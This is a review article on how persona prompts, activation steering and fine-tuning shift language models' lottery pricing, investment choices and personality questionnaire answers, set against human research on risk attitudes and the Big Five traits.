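# Induced risk attitudes and personality traits in language models' gambling and investment choices

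## Risk attitudes, personality traits and the ways to induce them in a language model

A risk attitude is how strongly someone prefers a guaranteed amount of money to a gamble that pays the same on average. Economists usually measure it with lotteries and investment tasks, while psychologists more often use questionnaires, and both have long studied how it relates to personality. Researchers now run the same tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model a personality or a risk attitude, then have it price lotteries, invest play money, gamble or fill in the questionnaires. The results are of practical interest. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), researchers at the bank NatWest and University College London expect language models to be used more widely in financial simulations, where risk tolerance matters a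 good deal.

A gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $0 = $90, which is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. If offered a certain sum instead of the gamble, most people would keep the gamble at $20, and most would take the money at $99. The certainty equivalent is the sum in between that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is below $90 for a risk-averse chooser, exactly $90 for a risk-neutral chooser, and above $90 for a risk-seeking chooser.

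Expected utility theory, the classical account in economics, describes risk attitude as the shape of a curve that relates an amount of money to its worth to someone. If worth grows with the square root of the amount, a 90% chance of $100 is worth 0.9 × √100 = 9, the same as a certain $81. That is less than the gamble's average payoff of $90, so the person is risk-averse. If worth grows with the square of the amount, the equivalent certain sum is about $95, and the person is risk-seeking. Blais and Weber (2006) point out in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* that "risk attitude" in this framework is only a label for the curve's shape, although people commonly take it for a personality trait.

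A single certainty equivalent isn't enough to establish a person's attitude to risk, though. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so someone who would sell the 90% gamble for $80 might also pay $10 for a 5% chance of $100, which is worth $5 on average. People also tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, has separate parameters for these tendencies, and estimating them requires prices for many gambles.

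### Questionnaires on personality and on risk

Personality psychologists commonly describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). They measure these traits by asking people to rate statements about themselves. The Big Five Inventory has 44 such statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). None of the sample items on UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a reference page from a Canadian business school, concerns money or danger. One of them, "I see myself as someone who is talkative", counts towards extraversion.

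In Blais and Weber's revised version of the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), people rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each of 30 things, such as investing 10% of their annual income in a new business venture or taking a weekend sky-diving class. The items cover five areas of life (ethical, financial, health and safety, social, recreational), and each area gets its own score. The separate scores matter a lot because, among 359 respondents, risk-taking varied about seven times as much within a person, from one area to another, as between people. Blais and Weber also cite earlier work in which people drawn to one kind of risk, such as bungee jumpers, could be quite cautious with money. On their account, a person's risk-taking differs across areas mostly because they perceive the risks differently, and the stable part of their attitude is how much perceived risk they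 will accept for a given benefit.

Both questionnaires collect self-reports, which are people's descriptions of their own traits or intentions. A language model's self-report is the set of ratings it produces, and these ratings don't lead to gains or losses for anyone.

### Prompts, activations and weights

The easiest way to induce a trait is a persona prompt, an instruction telling the model what kind of person to be or to answer as. The NatWest and University College London team used persona prompts to give GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, each Big Five trait at several levels of intensity. A prompt does not change the model itself. It stays in the model's input while the model answers, so a word in the prompt can affect an answer simply because the word fits the question.

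Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment and that the model updates layer by layer. A researcher can run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people, and subtract the average activations for the cautious set from the average for the bold set to get a direction, *v*. Later, while the model works on another question, the researcher replaces the activations *h* in chosen layers with *h* + α*v*. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards caution. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, chose this method because it lets them apply the same push whether the model is answering a questionnaire or playing a card game.

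Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A researcher might train a model on a set of lottery questions, each paired with the cautious answer. The resulting tendency persists without a persona in the prompt or an added direction. The researcher can't tell from the training alone whether the model has learned to be cautious in general or only to give certain answers to lottery questions.

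With any of these methods, the text that a researcher starts from can be more or less open about risk. A trait persona describes broad personality and leaves risk out. The one that Kocielnik and colleagues use for the risk-taking end includes "open-minded, imaginative, curious" and "outgoing, energetic, sociable". A risk persona states the attitude directly, as in "risk-seeking and bold". A task instruction is a direction for one particular task, and theirs for a card game in which every card turned over adds points until a loss card ends the round begins: "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". (They used these texts to build steering directions, but texts of the same sort can just as well go into a prompt.)

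How much we can conclude from a result depends heavily on which of these texts produced it. If a trait persona, such as a curious one, changes the price a model puts on the $100 gamble, the model must itself have linked curiosity to gambling, presumably from what people have written about curious people and gamblers. A risk persona already supplies that link, so the model only has to turn "bold" into a price or a number of cards. If a model turns over many cards after being told to, the result shows little more than that it followed the instruction.

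Some texts fall between these types. One description in Kocielnik and colleagues' set draws on DOSPERT and portrays a person who puts a big share of their income into a speculative stock. DOSPERT's investment items cover much the same content, so if a model given this description then rated those items higher, that would be weak evidence of any general change.

### Personality and risk-taking in people

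In *Personality and domain specific risk taking* (2005), Nicholson, Soane and colleagues had 2,041 people complete a Big Five inventory and report how often they took risks in recreation, health, career, finance, safety and social life. People who reported taking more risks scored higher on extraversion and openness and lower on neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Researchers, including Kocielnik and colleagues, often copy this pattern when they give a model a "risk-taking" Big Five profile.

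Personality traits are not strongly related to people's propensity to take risks. Highhouse, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Is risk propensity unique from the big five factors of personality?*, pooled 133 samples with 69,125 people and found the largest correlation for openness, at .30. All five traits together accounted for 22% of the variance in risk propensity. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* mistakenly credits that 22% to openness alone, but a correlation of .30 corresponds to 9%. The error matters when judging whether a persona makes a model act like a person. Going by this correlation, someone one standard deviation more open than average is about 0.3 standard deviations more inclined to take risks. A persona with the same increase in openness that turned a cautious model into a reckless one would greatly exaggerate the human pattern.

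It is also less certain which trait best predicts risk taking than it appears from the pooled figure. *Personality Profile of Risk Takers*, a study of two samples with DOSPERT and a general risk questionnaire, found that extraversion and agreeableness were the main predictors. Among the narrower components of the Big Five traits, responsibility, which is part of conscientiousness, explained most of what the Big Five could explain.

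Most of this evidence compares one questionnaire with another. Measures of risk-taking agree much less when they include behavioural tasks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures of risk-taking over a day. These included lotteries, the card game described above (the Columbia Card Task) and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon adds money and a burst loses what that balloon has earned. The average correlation was 0.20 between questionnaires on willingness to take risks, 0.08 between behavioural tasks, and 0.06 between the tasks and the questionnaires.

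Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference that was stable over time. The scores of 109 people retested after six months correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. But the factor came from questionnaires and reported habits such as smoking, and it explained little or none of the behaviour in the tasks. Choices among different lotteries shared a narrower factor of their own. A person's choices can therefore be consistent across several lotteries but be of little use for predicting how far they will pump a balloon.

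Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on more than 350 measures and found an average correlation of 0.17 between them. The correlation fell to about 0.1 or less between measures of different types, such as a questionnaire and a task. Tasks are noisier than questionnaires, but noise seems to explain little of this pattern. Differences in the measures' reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the correlations, far less than whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest, among other things, that a tightly structured laboratory task may override a person's own tendencies, and that skill with numbers may distort the result.

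A smaller study, *Risky reflections* (Balasuriya, Guo and Yang, 2025), more closely resembles the investment experiments that researchers run on models. Its 357 participants in China took a 120-item personality test and stated how much investment risk they liked to take. They then divided 1,000 points of virtual capital among three risky assets and cash over eight rounds, seeing their results after each one. Stated and simulated risk-taking correlated at 0.20. With age and gender held constant, extraversion predicted higher stated risk-taking and neuroticism predicted lower, but no trait predicted how risky the simulated portfolios were. Among the 238 participants who traded shares, the amount they had invested correlated at 0.24 with stated risk-taking but only 0.02 with simulated risk-taking.

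Personality was related to how people reacted to results. Participants low in extraversion became more cautious after good returns, and those high in openness took more risk after poor ones. Balasuriya and colleagues tested five such interactions, and these two had p-values around .03, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. If they replicate, personality can affect choices over a sequence of bets without changing the average level of risk.

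### One attitude or a response to wording

These human correlations are not a ready-made standard for models, because they compare different people with each other, whereas a persona experiment compares one model with itself, with and without the persona. A closer human counterpart would be to make people more cautious and then give them the whole battery of tests. Still, given the human data, a model whose questionnaire answers and bets disagree may well resemble people in that respect, so the resemblance is no evidence that it has a single attitude to risk.

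Consistent effects across tasks would be evidence that a persona has induced a single risk attitude. Suppose that a persona with the words "you are risk-averse" lowers a model's certainty equivalent for the $100 gamble from $90 to $80. If the persona has induced one attitude, the model should also choose a certain $85 over the gamble when offered both, keep more of a portfolio in cash, stop sooner in a game where every further step endangers the winnings, and give lower ratings to DOSPERT's financial items. Sky-diving is a less fair test because people's risk attitudes vary so much from one area of life to another. A stronger persona should strengthen all of these effects, the opposite persona should reverse them, and a paraphrase should make little difference.

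If the model is responding to the prompt's wording instead, the effect might appear only in questionnaires whose items resemble the persona, or vanish when the researcher swaps an adjective for a synonym. An instruction to turn over as many cards as possible could also push a model towards larger numbers in general, which happen to be the risky choices in the card game. A task in which the model states how much money to keep safe would distinguish a preference for larger numbers from a preference for risk, because there the larger number is the cautious answer.

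Developers who use a questionnaire as a quick check on a model, and those who write "be risk-averse" once and rely on it in every task, both assume that a single disposition underlies the model's self-report and its choices. When the two disagree, Kocielnik and colleagues see three possible explanations. The model may compute them from different internal representations. It may have one representation but use it differently when it produces a rating and when it produces an action. Or the questionnaire and the task may have put the model into such different states from the start that the results were never comparable. Inputs and outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

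## Pricing lotteries under Big Five personas

A stated price measures risk attitude more finely than a single choice does. If a model takes a guaranteed $85 over the $100 gamble, its price for the gamble is below $85. A persona that lowered that price from $84 to $70 would not change the choice.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory first converts each outcome *x* into a subjective value:

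v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

It then converts each probability *p* into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Multiplying each outcome's value by its weight and adding the results gives the worth of the gamble. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with the same worth. (When a gamble has two different gains or two different losses, the full theory computes the weights from cumulative probabilities. The simple sum is enough for the examples here.)

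The parameter α measures sensitivity to gains. If it is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, and the chooser is risk-averse for gains. If it is above 1, the chooser is risk-seeking. The parameter β measures sensitivity to losses and has the opposite effect on risk-taking. If it is below 1, losing a second $50 hurts less than losing the first, so the chooser prefers a 50% chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $50. Loss aversion, λ, is the weight of losses relative to gains. The last parameter, γ, changes how the chooser weighs probabilities. If it is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. It can differ between gains and losses, in which case the two versions are φ+ and φ−. A chooser with all parameters equal to 1 prices every gamble at its expected value.

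A risk-neutral chooser prices a 90% chance of $100 at $90. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median estimates for people include α = 0.88 for the value function and φ+ = 0.61 for the probability weighting function. With these parameters, $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the 90% probability has a weight of about 0.71. The product is about 41, the same value as receiving $68 for sure, so the lottery's price is $22 below its expected value. Most of this discount comes from probability weighting. The value function alone would give a price of about $89, and the weighting function alone about $71.

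Measuring loss aversion requires a gamble with both a possible gain and a possible loss. An even chance of winning $15 or losing $9 is worth $3 on average. With the median human parameters, which include λ = 2.25, its certainty equivalent is about −$1, meaning that a person with those parameters would pay about $1 to avoid the bet.

### The experiment

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* used these parameters to look for effects of personality. The NatWest and University College London team wrote its persona prompts from pairs of opposite adjectives, 12 of them for openness. One pair runs from "extremely unimaginative" at level 1 through "unimaginative" at level 3 and "imaginative" at level 7 to "extremely imaginative" at level 9. Each prompt lists all the adjectives for one trait at one level and tells the model to respond to match the description. The prompt for low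 conscientiousness at level 2 begins "I'm very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy".

The team drew 56 gambles at random from choices13k, a dataset from a large study of human decisions. The dataset has no human certainty equivalents, which reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers. The team describes all 56 gambles as mixed, meaning each has a possible gain and a possible loss. But its printed list has only 32 mixed gambles, plus 19 with no possible loss and five with no possible gain. One of those five is a certain loss of $5 rather than a gamble. With so few pure losses, the estimate of β depends heavily on the mixed gambles, where it is harder to separate from λ.

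The team asked the model to state its certainty equivalent for each gamble directly. It asked for the "least positive" amount the model would accept instead of the gamble when the expected value was positive, and the "most negative" amount when the expected value was negative. The model gave its reasoning before the number, following the cue "Let's think about this step by step". The team ran each condition 15 times with some randomness in the model's output, then searched for the parameters that minimised the average squared gap between the stated prices and those the theory predicts.

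This wording limits how a persona can affect the price, since the requested answer must have the same sign as the expected value. For example, one of the 56 gambles is an even chance of winning $15 or losing $9. A persona as loss-averse as the median person would price it below zero, but the question calls for a positive amount. Asking for step-by-step reasoning probably also encourages the model to calculate the expected value and report it.

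### Prices without a persona

Without a persona, the larger models were close to risk-neutral. These are the median estimates from the published version:

| | α | β | λ | φ+ | φ− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
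| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People (1992) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The two Gemini models' estimates had no spread. GPT-4o mini's loss aversion estimate of 0.74 had a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.33, so it is not good evidence that the model weighs losses less than gains.

GPT-4o also priced the 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's own study, for which there are median prices from 25 graduate students. GPT-4o's median price was exactly the expected value for 54 of them. Its median price for a 95% chance of $100 was $95, while the students' was $78. For a 1% chance of $200, its median was $2 and theirs was $10.

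### The effect of openness

The team then induced openness at levels 1, 3, 7 and 9 and correlated the level with the fitted parameters. (GPT-4 Turbo also had a level 5.) In people, according to earlier work that the team cites, openness goes with more risk-taking for gains and less for losses. A model that follows this pattern has positive correlations for both α and β. Asterisks mark the results that the team reports as significant at the 5% level or better:

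| | Gains (α) | Losses (β) | Loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* | −0.30* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* | −0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* | 0.47* |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* | −0.06 |

Only two of the seven models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, follow the human pattern. The abstract attributes this pattern to "advanced models", but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger of the two Gemini models, shows the opposite pattern for gains. The abstract also says the smaller variants show no bias. In the table, that is true of GPT-4o mini, but Claude 3 Haiku has two significant correlations and Gemini 1.5 Flash has a stronger one for gains than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's finer grades of significance are also unreliable. Claude 3 Haiku's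 correlation of −0.34 is marked as more significant than GPT-4o's 0.44, which can't be right if both come from the same number of runs.

These rank correlations measure how consistently a parameter rises with the level of openness, but not how far it rises. The preprint of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, which used an earlier version of GPT-4o, reports that α rose by 0.039 per level, or about 0.3 from level 1 to level 9. With no distortion of probabilities, a rise of about that size, from 0.69 to 1, would move the price of a 50% chance of $100 from about $37 to $50, but the price of the 90% gamble only from $86 to $90. The effect could therefore be large for some gambles and small for others. Neither version of the paper reports correlations for the weighting parameters φ+ and φ−, which account for most of the human discount on the 90% gamble.

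GPT-4o was not risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses at any level of openness. High openness only made it less risk-averse for gains than low openness did. The researchers stress this limit and warn people who design personalities for simulated agents about it. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, went from risk-averse at low openness to risk-seeking at high openness for gains, and the reverse for losses.

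GPT-4 Turbo followed the human pattern only within two groups of openness levels, a lower one (1 and 3) and an upper one (5, 7 and 9). Across all the levels, the preprint found a significant slope in the opposite direction (−0.096 per level for α), while the published version found no significant correlation. The team says that "socially conservative" appears only in the lower group and "socially progressive" only in the upper, and suggests that GPT-4 Turbo responds to qualifiers such as "extremely" but doesn't connect opposite adjectives. But in the team's printed recipe, level 5 has the form "neither socially conservative nor socially progressive", which contains both. Whatever the exact cause, GPT-4 Turbo's price depended on which words expressed a level of openness.

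### Openness or arithmetic

None of the openness adjectives is about risk, danger or money. The closest are "spontaneous" and "curious", with "predictable" and "uninquisitive" as their opposites. The extraversion adjectives are much closer to risk, with "bold" against "timid" and "adventurous and daring" against "unadventurous". But extraversion's correlation with α was 0.21 and not significant. This counts against the simplest version of the wording explanation, in which GPT-4o matches daring words to risky prices, because extraversion should then have had the strongest effect on α.

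The openness list also changes how intelligent the persona is. Its low end includes "unintelligent", "unanalytical" and "unsophisticated", and its high end includes "intelligent" and "analytical". A model playing an extremely unintelligent and unanalytical person may well do the sums badly or skip them, so its prices will stray from the expected value, while a model playing an extremely analytical person will calculate the expected value and report it. In the fit, α and β could then rise towards 1 and stop there as openness increases. GPT-4o's results are consistent with this, so its "openness effect" may largely reflect how well the persona does arithmetic. Claude 3 Sonnet's results are harder to explain this way, since doing the sums correctly wouldn't make a model risk-seeking.

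The team didn't test this, though it could have removed the three pairs of adjectives about intellect or given the same personas some arithmetic problems. It acknowledges that it had no control condition with randomly assigned trait prompts. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did check their models' abilities after inducing a different trait, a preference for either logic ("Thinking") or personal values ("Feeling"). Persona prompts lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, by up to 5.65 percentage points on school science questions. Even a persona prompt that doesn't mention intelligence can therefore make a model less accurate.

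Kocielnik and colleagues kept risk vocabulary out of their trait descriptions, but one phrase for high openness includes "comfortable with ambiguity and change", which is fairly close to being comfortable with uncertainty. Openness is difficult to describe without referring to intellect or some tolerance of the unknown.

### The other four traits

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with the remaining traits, and none correlated significantly with α or β. The correlations were 0.00 and −0.06 for conscientiousness, and −0.03 and −0.06 for neuroticism. In people, both traits are usually associated with less risk-taking.

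A null result could mean that the prompt failed to induce the trait. The paper's appendix reports checks for this on all five traits in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 50 runs of the Big Five Inventory at each level, although its limitations section mentions only the check for openness in GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average conscientiousness score rose from 1.3 to 5.0 on the five-point scale, and its neuroticism score from 1.0 to 5.0. GPT-4o mini's openness score rose from 1.0 to 4.5. The prompts clearly changed the questionnaire answers, so a failure to induce the traits, as measured by the questionnaire, doesn't explain the null results in GPT-4o or the one for openness in GPT-4o mini. The paper has no such checks for the Claude and Gemini models.

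This check is weaker than it looks because the prompt and the questionnaire share vocabulary. For example, "talkative" appears in both the extraversion prompt and one of the inventory's items. Also, when the team varied GPT-4o's openness, its average scores for the other four traits all stayed suspiciously close to the midpoint of the scale, between 2.9 and 3.1. Yet without a persona, GPT-4o had described itself on a longer questionnaire as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than people. It seems to have answered from the description in the prompt and chosen the neutral option for anything the description didn't cover. A model answering this way could score 5.0 for neuroticism and still price a gamble at its expected value, because "extremely tense, extremely nervous" doesn't specify how to price one.

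The team attributes GPT-4o's limited risk-taking without a persona partly to its high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness. The null results also undermine this explanation, because if those traits were responsible, changing them by prompt should have changed α or β.

Loss aversion gave less stable results. This is how each trait correlated with λ in the two versions:

| | Preprint | Published version |
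|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.55* | −0.30* |
| Conscientiousness | −0.30* | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | −0.46* | −0.08 |
| Agreeableness | −0.68* | −0.44* |
| Neuroticism | 0.37* | −0.04 |

In the preprint, more neurotic personas were more averse to losses, as one would expect, but this effect is absent from the published version. The published version also used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of the May one, rank correlations instead of Pearson, 15 runs instead of 10, and four levels of each trait instead of five. Any of these changes could explain the difference. An effect that disappears between two versions of the same model, or with a different correlation coefficient, is too unreliable to use in designing a simulated investor. The links between λ and both openness and agreeableness are somewhat more credible because they kept their sign and significance, though both became weaker.

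### How the question affects the price

The team asked for prices directly because an earlier method had failed. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, showed a model a gamble, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the model had to accept or reject each sure amount in place of the gamble. For a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, the sure losses ranged from $50 to $100. The certainty equivalent lies where the model switches from accepting to rejecting, and a second round with finer steps locates it more precisely. Ross and colleagues required a single consistent switching point in more than 80% of a model's answers. Of the nine models they tried, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met this requirement.

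When the NatWest team tried this method on GPT-4o, the model often confused the sizes of negative amounts. The amounts were also spaced too closely at the small end. In the example above, the two largest sure losses are $82.29 and $100, and the expected loss of $95 falls in the wide gap between them. Personality prompts made the results worse, and the model often accepted all seven amounts or rejected all seven. No attitude to risk can justify either answer, because the list runs from the gamble's best outcome to its worst, so anyone should accept the certain $50 loss and reject the certain $100 loss. The team doesn't identify the cause. The persona may have changed how the model used the words "accept" and "reject", or made it follow the task less closely.

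Direct pricing produced fewer outliers. The preprint also calls it more accurate because its prices were closer to the expected value. This reasoning is circular because risk neutrality means pricing lotteries at their expected value, so choosing the method on that basis favors the finding that GPT-4o is risk-neutral.

Ross and colleagues had already tried to change GPT-4's risk attitude without using personality traits. Telling it to be risk-averse or loss-averse shifted its value function only slightly for gains. For losses, telling it not to be risk-averse shifted the function in the wrong direction. A single worked example of a risk-averse or loss-averse choice had the intended effect, but giving one example for gains and another for losses confused the model. When GPT-4 role-played a teenager or a senior citizen, its loss aversion fell but its risk aversion did not change.

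The findings on loss aversion may not be sound. The NatWest team objects that Ross and colleagues took their gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, where no gamble has both a gain and a loss. In a gamble with only losses, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies the value of both the gamble and the sure loss, so it cancels out and cannot be estimated from the prices. However, Ross and colleagues write that they also used mixed gambles. The NatWest team's preprint presents the objection as an inference, while the published version states it as fact.

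Other researchers have used quite different questions. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much the model would pay to enter a gamble when it starts with $100. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses a list of choices between two gambles. The first gamble always offers a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10, while the top prize of the second rises from $68 to $1,700. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the second gamble when its top prize reaches $150, and switching only at a higher prize suggests caution.

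| | Answer | Reasoning | Expected value in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* | Amount acceptable instead of the gamble | Before the answer | No |
| Ross and colleagues | Accept or reject seven sure amounts | After the answer | Yes |
| *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* | Highest price to enter the gamble | None | No |
| *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* | Choice between two gambles | None | No |

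These differences matter even for a fully consistent human chooser, because the most that someone with $100 would pay for a gamble can differ from the least they would accept instead of it. We also can't assume that language models are consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models both for the most that a user would pay for a product and for the price change that would make two offers equally attractive, and, as its title states, the answers are inconsistent. The paper concerns consumer goods, but nothing suggests that models would be more consistent about gambles.

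Stating the expected value in the prompt can also change a model's choices. Liu and colleagues trained Thinking and Feeling variants of four small open-weight models and had them choose between risky options, first without the expected payoffs and then with them. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the expected payoffs changed 82.5% of the Thinking variant's choices and 50% of the Feeling variant's. The Thinking variant was more sensitive to the addition in all four models. The size of a trait's apparent effect on risk-taking can thus depend on whether the prompt states the expected value. This may partly explain why GPT-4 hardly responded to Ross and colleagues' instructions, since every prompt gave it the risk-neutral answer.

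### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the openness experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the correlations above describe models that their developers have long since replaced. The risk-neutral baseline has more recent support. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models without a persona chose a gamble over a sure option. GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 3% of those with a lower one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 97% and 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a little more cautious, at 84% and 11%. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, took 54% of the gambles with a lower expected value than the sure option.

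When the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled 28% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 32%. These models seem to have a mild preference for certainty that a clear difference in expected value usually hides, so a persona might have its largest effect when expected values are close. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds little sign of loss aversion in reasoning versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family, with λ near 1 in even bets between a gain and a loss.

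However, risk neutrality is far from universal across task formats. In a betting task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that its GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and o4-mini were strongly risk-seeking. A baseline from one pricing question is therefore not a safe basis for judging a persona's effect in other formats. Some newer experiments deliberately vary the question. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) presents its gambles both as stated probabilities and as histories of past payoffs, in two orders and with three different instructions about explaining the answer. Nobody appears to have tested Big Five personas on pricing questions with comparable variations.

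Liu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a repetition, using choices13k again but with binary choices, trained traits and models from 2024. When the odds were known, the Thinking variant chose the lottery with less variable payoffs more often than the Feeling variant in three of the four models. Training changed accuracy on the ability tests by less than 1.2 percentage points in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a loss of basic competence probably doesn't explain the difference. But when the odds were unknown, the Thinking variant was more willing than the Feeling variant to pick a machine with few past results, in all four models. In Llama 3.2 3B, it did so 84% of the time, compared with 31% for the Feeling variant.

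## Simulated investments and investor questionnaires

A language model can price a lottery by calculating its expected value, which leaves a persona little to influence. A persona can have more influence on a choice among investments with the same average payoff, because calculating expected value doesn't identify a best option. In *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (2024), Borman, Pizzato and three colleagues, all at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, used a task of this kind to test whether GPT-4 with a given Big Five profile invests the way people with that profile do.

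### Five companies and 243 profiles

Each persona prompt lists the five traits with a level for each, such as "Neuroticism: High". Each trait has three possible levels, and the team ran all 243 combinations. The prompts don't describe the traits, so GPT-4 has to infer what high neuroticism means for an investor.

The model has $1,000 to put into one of five companies. The last column assumes that a loss takes the whole stake:

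| | Stated return | Chance of losing the investment | Average left from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5% | 10% | $945 |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% | $945 |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% | $945 |
| Ruby ("eco-conscious") | 25% | 30% | $875 |
| Sapphire ("cutting edge") | 80% | 60% | $720 |

The team made Diamond, Platinum and Emerald equal on average so that the choice among them would depend on risk appetite. But investing in any of the five companies loses money on average, and the model can't keep the cash instead. The prompt also describes the returns as "expected". If GPT-4 took this to mean averages that already allow for losses, Emerald would look like the best investment, and choosing it would not be evidence of a taste for risk.

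Before investing, the model can research each company up to five times, either independently or by talking to an expert. The research produces no information. After each step, the team resends the prompt with an updated count until the model invests or has used all 25 steps.

The team counted an investment in Emerald or Sapphire as risky and a short research period as impulsive. It measured learning style by how much of the research the model did independently, and environmental interest by how often the model researched Ruby. The same personas answered a nine-question survey on these four subjects.

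### Results by trait

Borman and colleagues took the expected direction of each effect from earlier research on people. This table shows which of the two tests matched it:

| | Learning style | Impulsivity | Risk appetite | Environmental interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Simulation only | Simulation only | Both | Both |
| Conscientiousness | Both | Both | Simulation only | No benchmark |
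| Extraversion | Simulation only | Both | Both | Neither |
| Agreeableness | Both | Simulation only | Simulation only | Both |
| Neuroticism | Both | Neither | Both | No benchmark |

In the simulation, high conscientiousness made GPT-4 do more research, do more of it independently, and choose safer companies. The survey results matched expectations for learning style and impulsivity but not for risk. Conscientiousness had no significant effect on whether the model invested in Ruby.

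High neuroticism made the model rely more on experts and choose safer companies, both as expected. It also shortened the research, although the team expected anxious people to spend longer planning. Under most of the highly neurotic profiles, GPT-4 took fewer than five of the 25 possible steps. The expectation of longer planning is open to dispute, since some personality inventories count impulsiveness as part of neuroticism. The team also expected neuroticism to have a negative effect on investing in Ruby, but found no significant effect.

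GPT-4 didn't keep the traits fully separate. The assigned trait levels were uncorrelated across the 243 combinations, but the model's openness and neuroticism scores on a Big Five questionnaire correlated at −0.43. It evidently plays anxious people as less open, so some of the caution under high neuroticism may come from lower openness.

These effects on risk appetite differ from the results of the lottery experiment, where neither conscientiousness nor neuroticism changed GPT-4o's prices. One possible reason is the equal average payoffs. Another is that Borman and colleagues prompted the model to ensure that "all actions taken align with these personality traits", which in effect told it to find a use for every trait.

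The neuroticism result may also be specific to GPT-4. Borman and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's results as largely similar, but in their table for that model, higher neuroticism is associated with a greater appetite for risk (a coefficient of 0.14), the opposite of GPT-4's result in both tests. It is unclear which test the table's numbers come from, because it is labeled as survey results but has a row for investing in environmental products, which they say they could measure only in the simulation.

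### Was the simulation closer to human behaviour?

Borman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 represents people more accurately when it performs a task than when it answers a survey. The simulation matched 16 of the 18 expected directions, while the survey matched 10, about as many as guessing would.

But the two tests measured different things. The survey's risk items ask how much danger of losing money the persona perceives and how much profit it expects, without naming an investment. The simulation records how much risk the model accepts. Blais and Weber's work on people distinguishes perceiving risk from accepting it, which could explain the pattern here. An anxious person plausibly sees more danger, so the survey would pick up neuroticism. A conscientious person might see the same danger as everyone else but decline the risk, which the survey would miss. The simulation may have done better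 simply because it measured risk acceptance.

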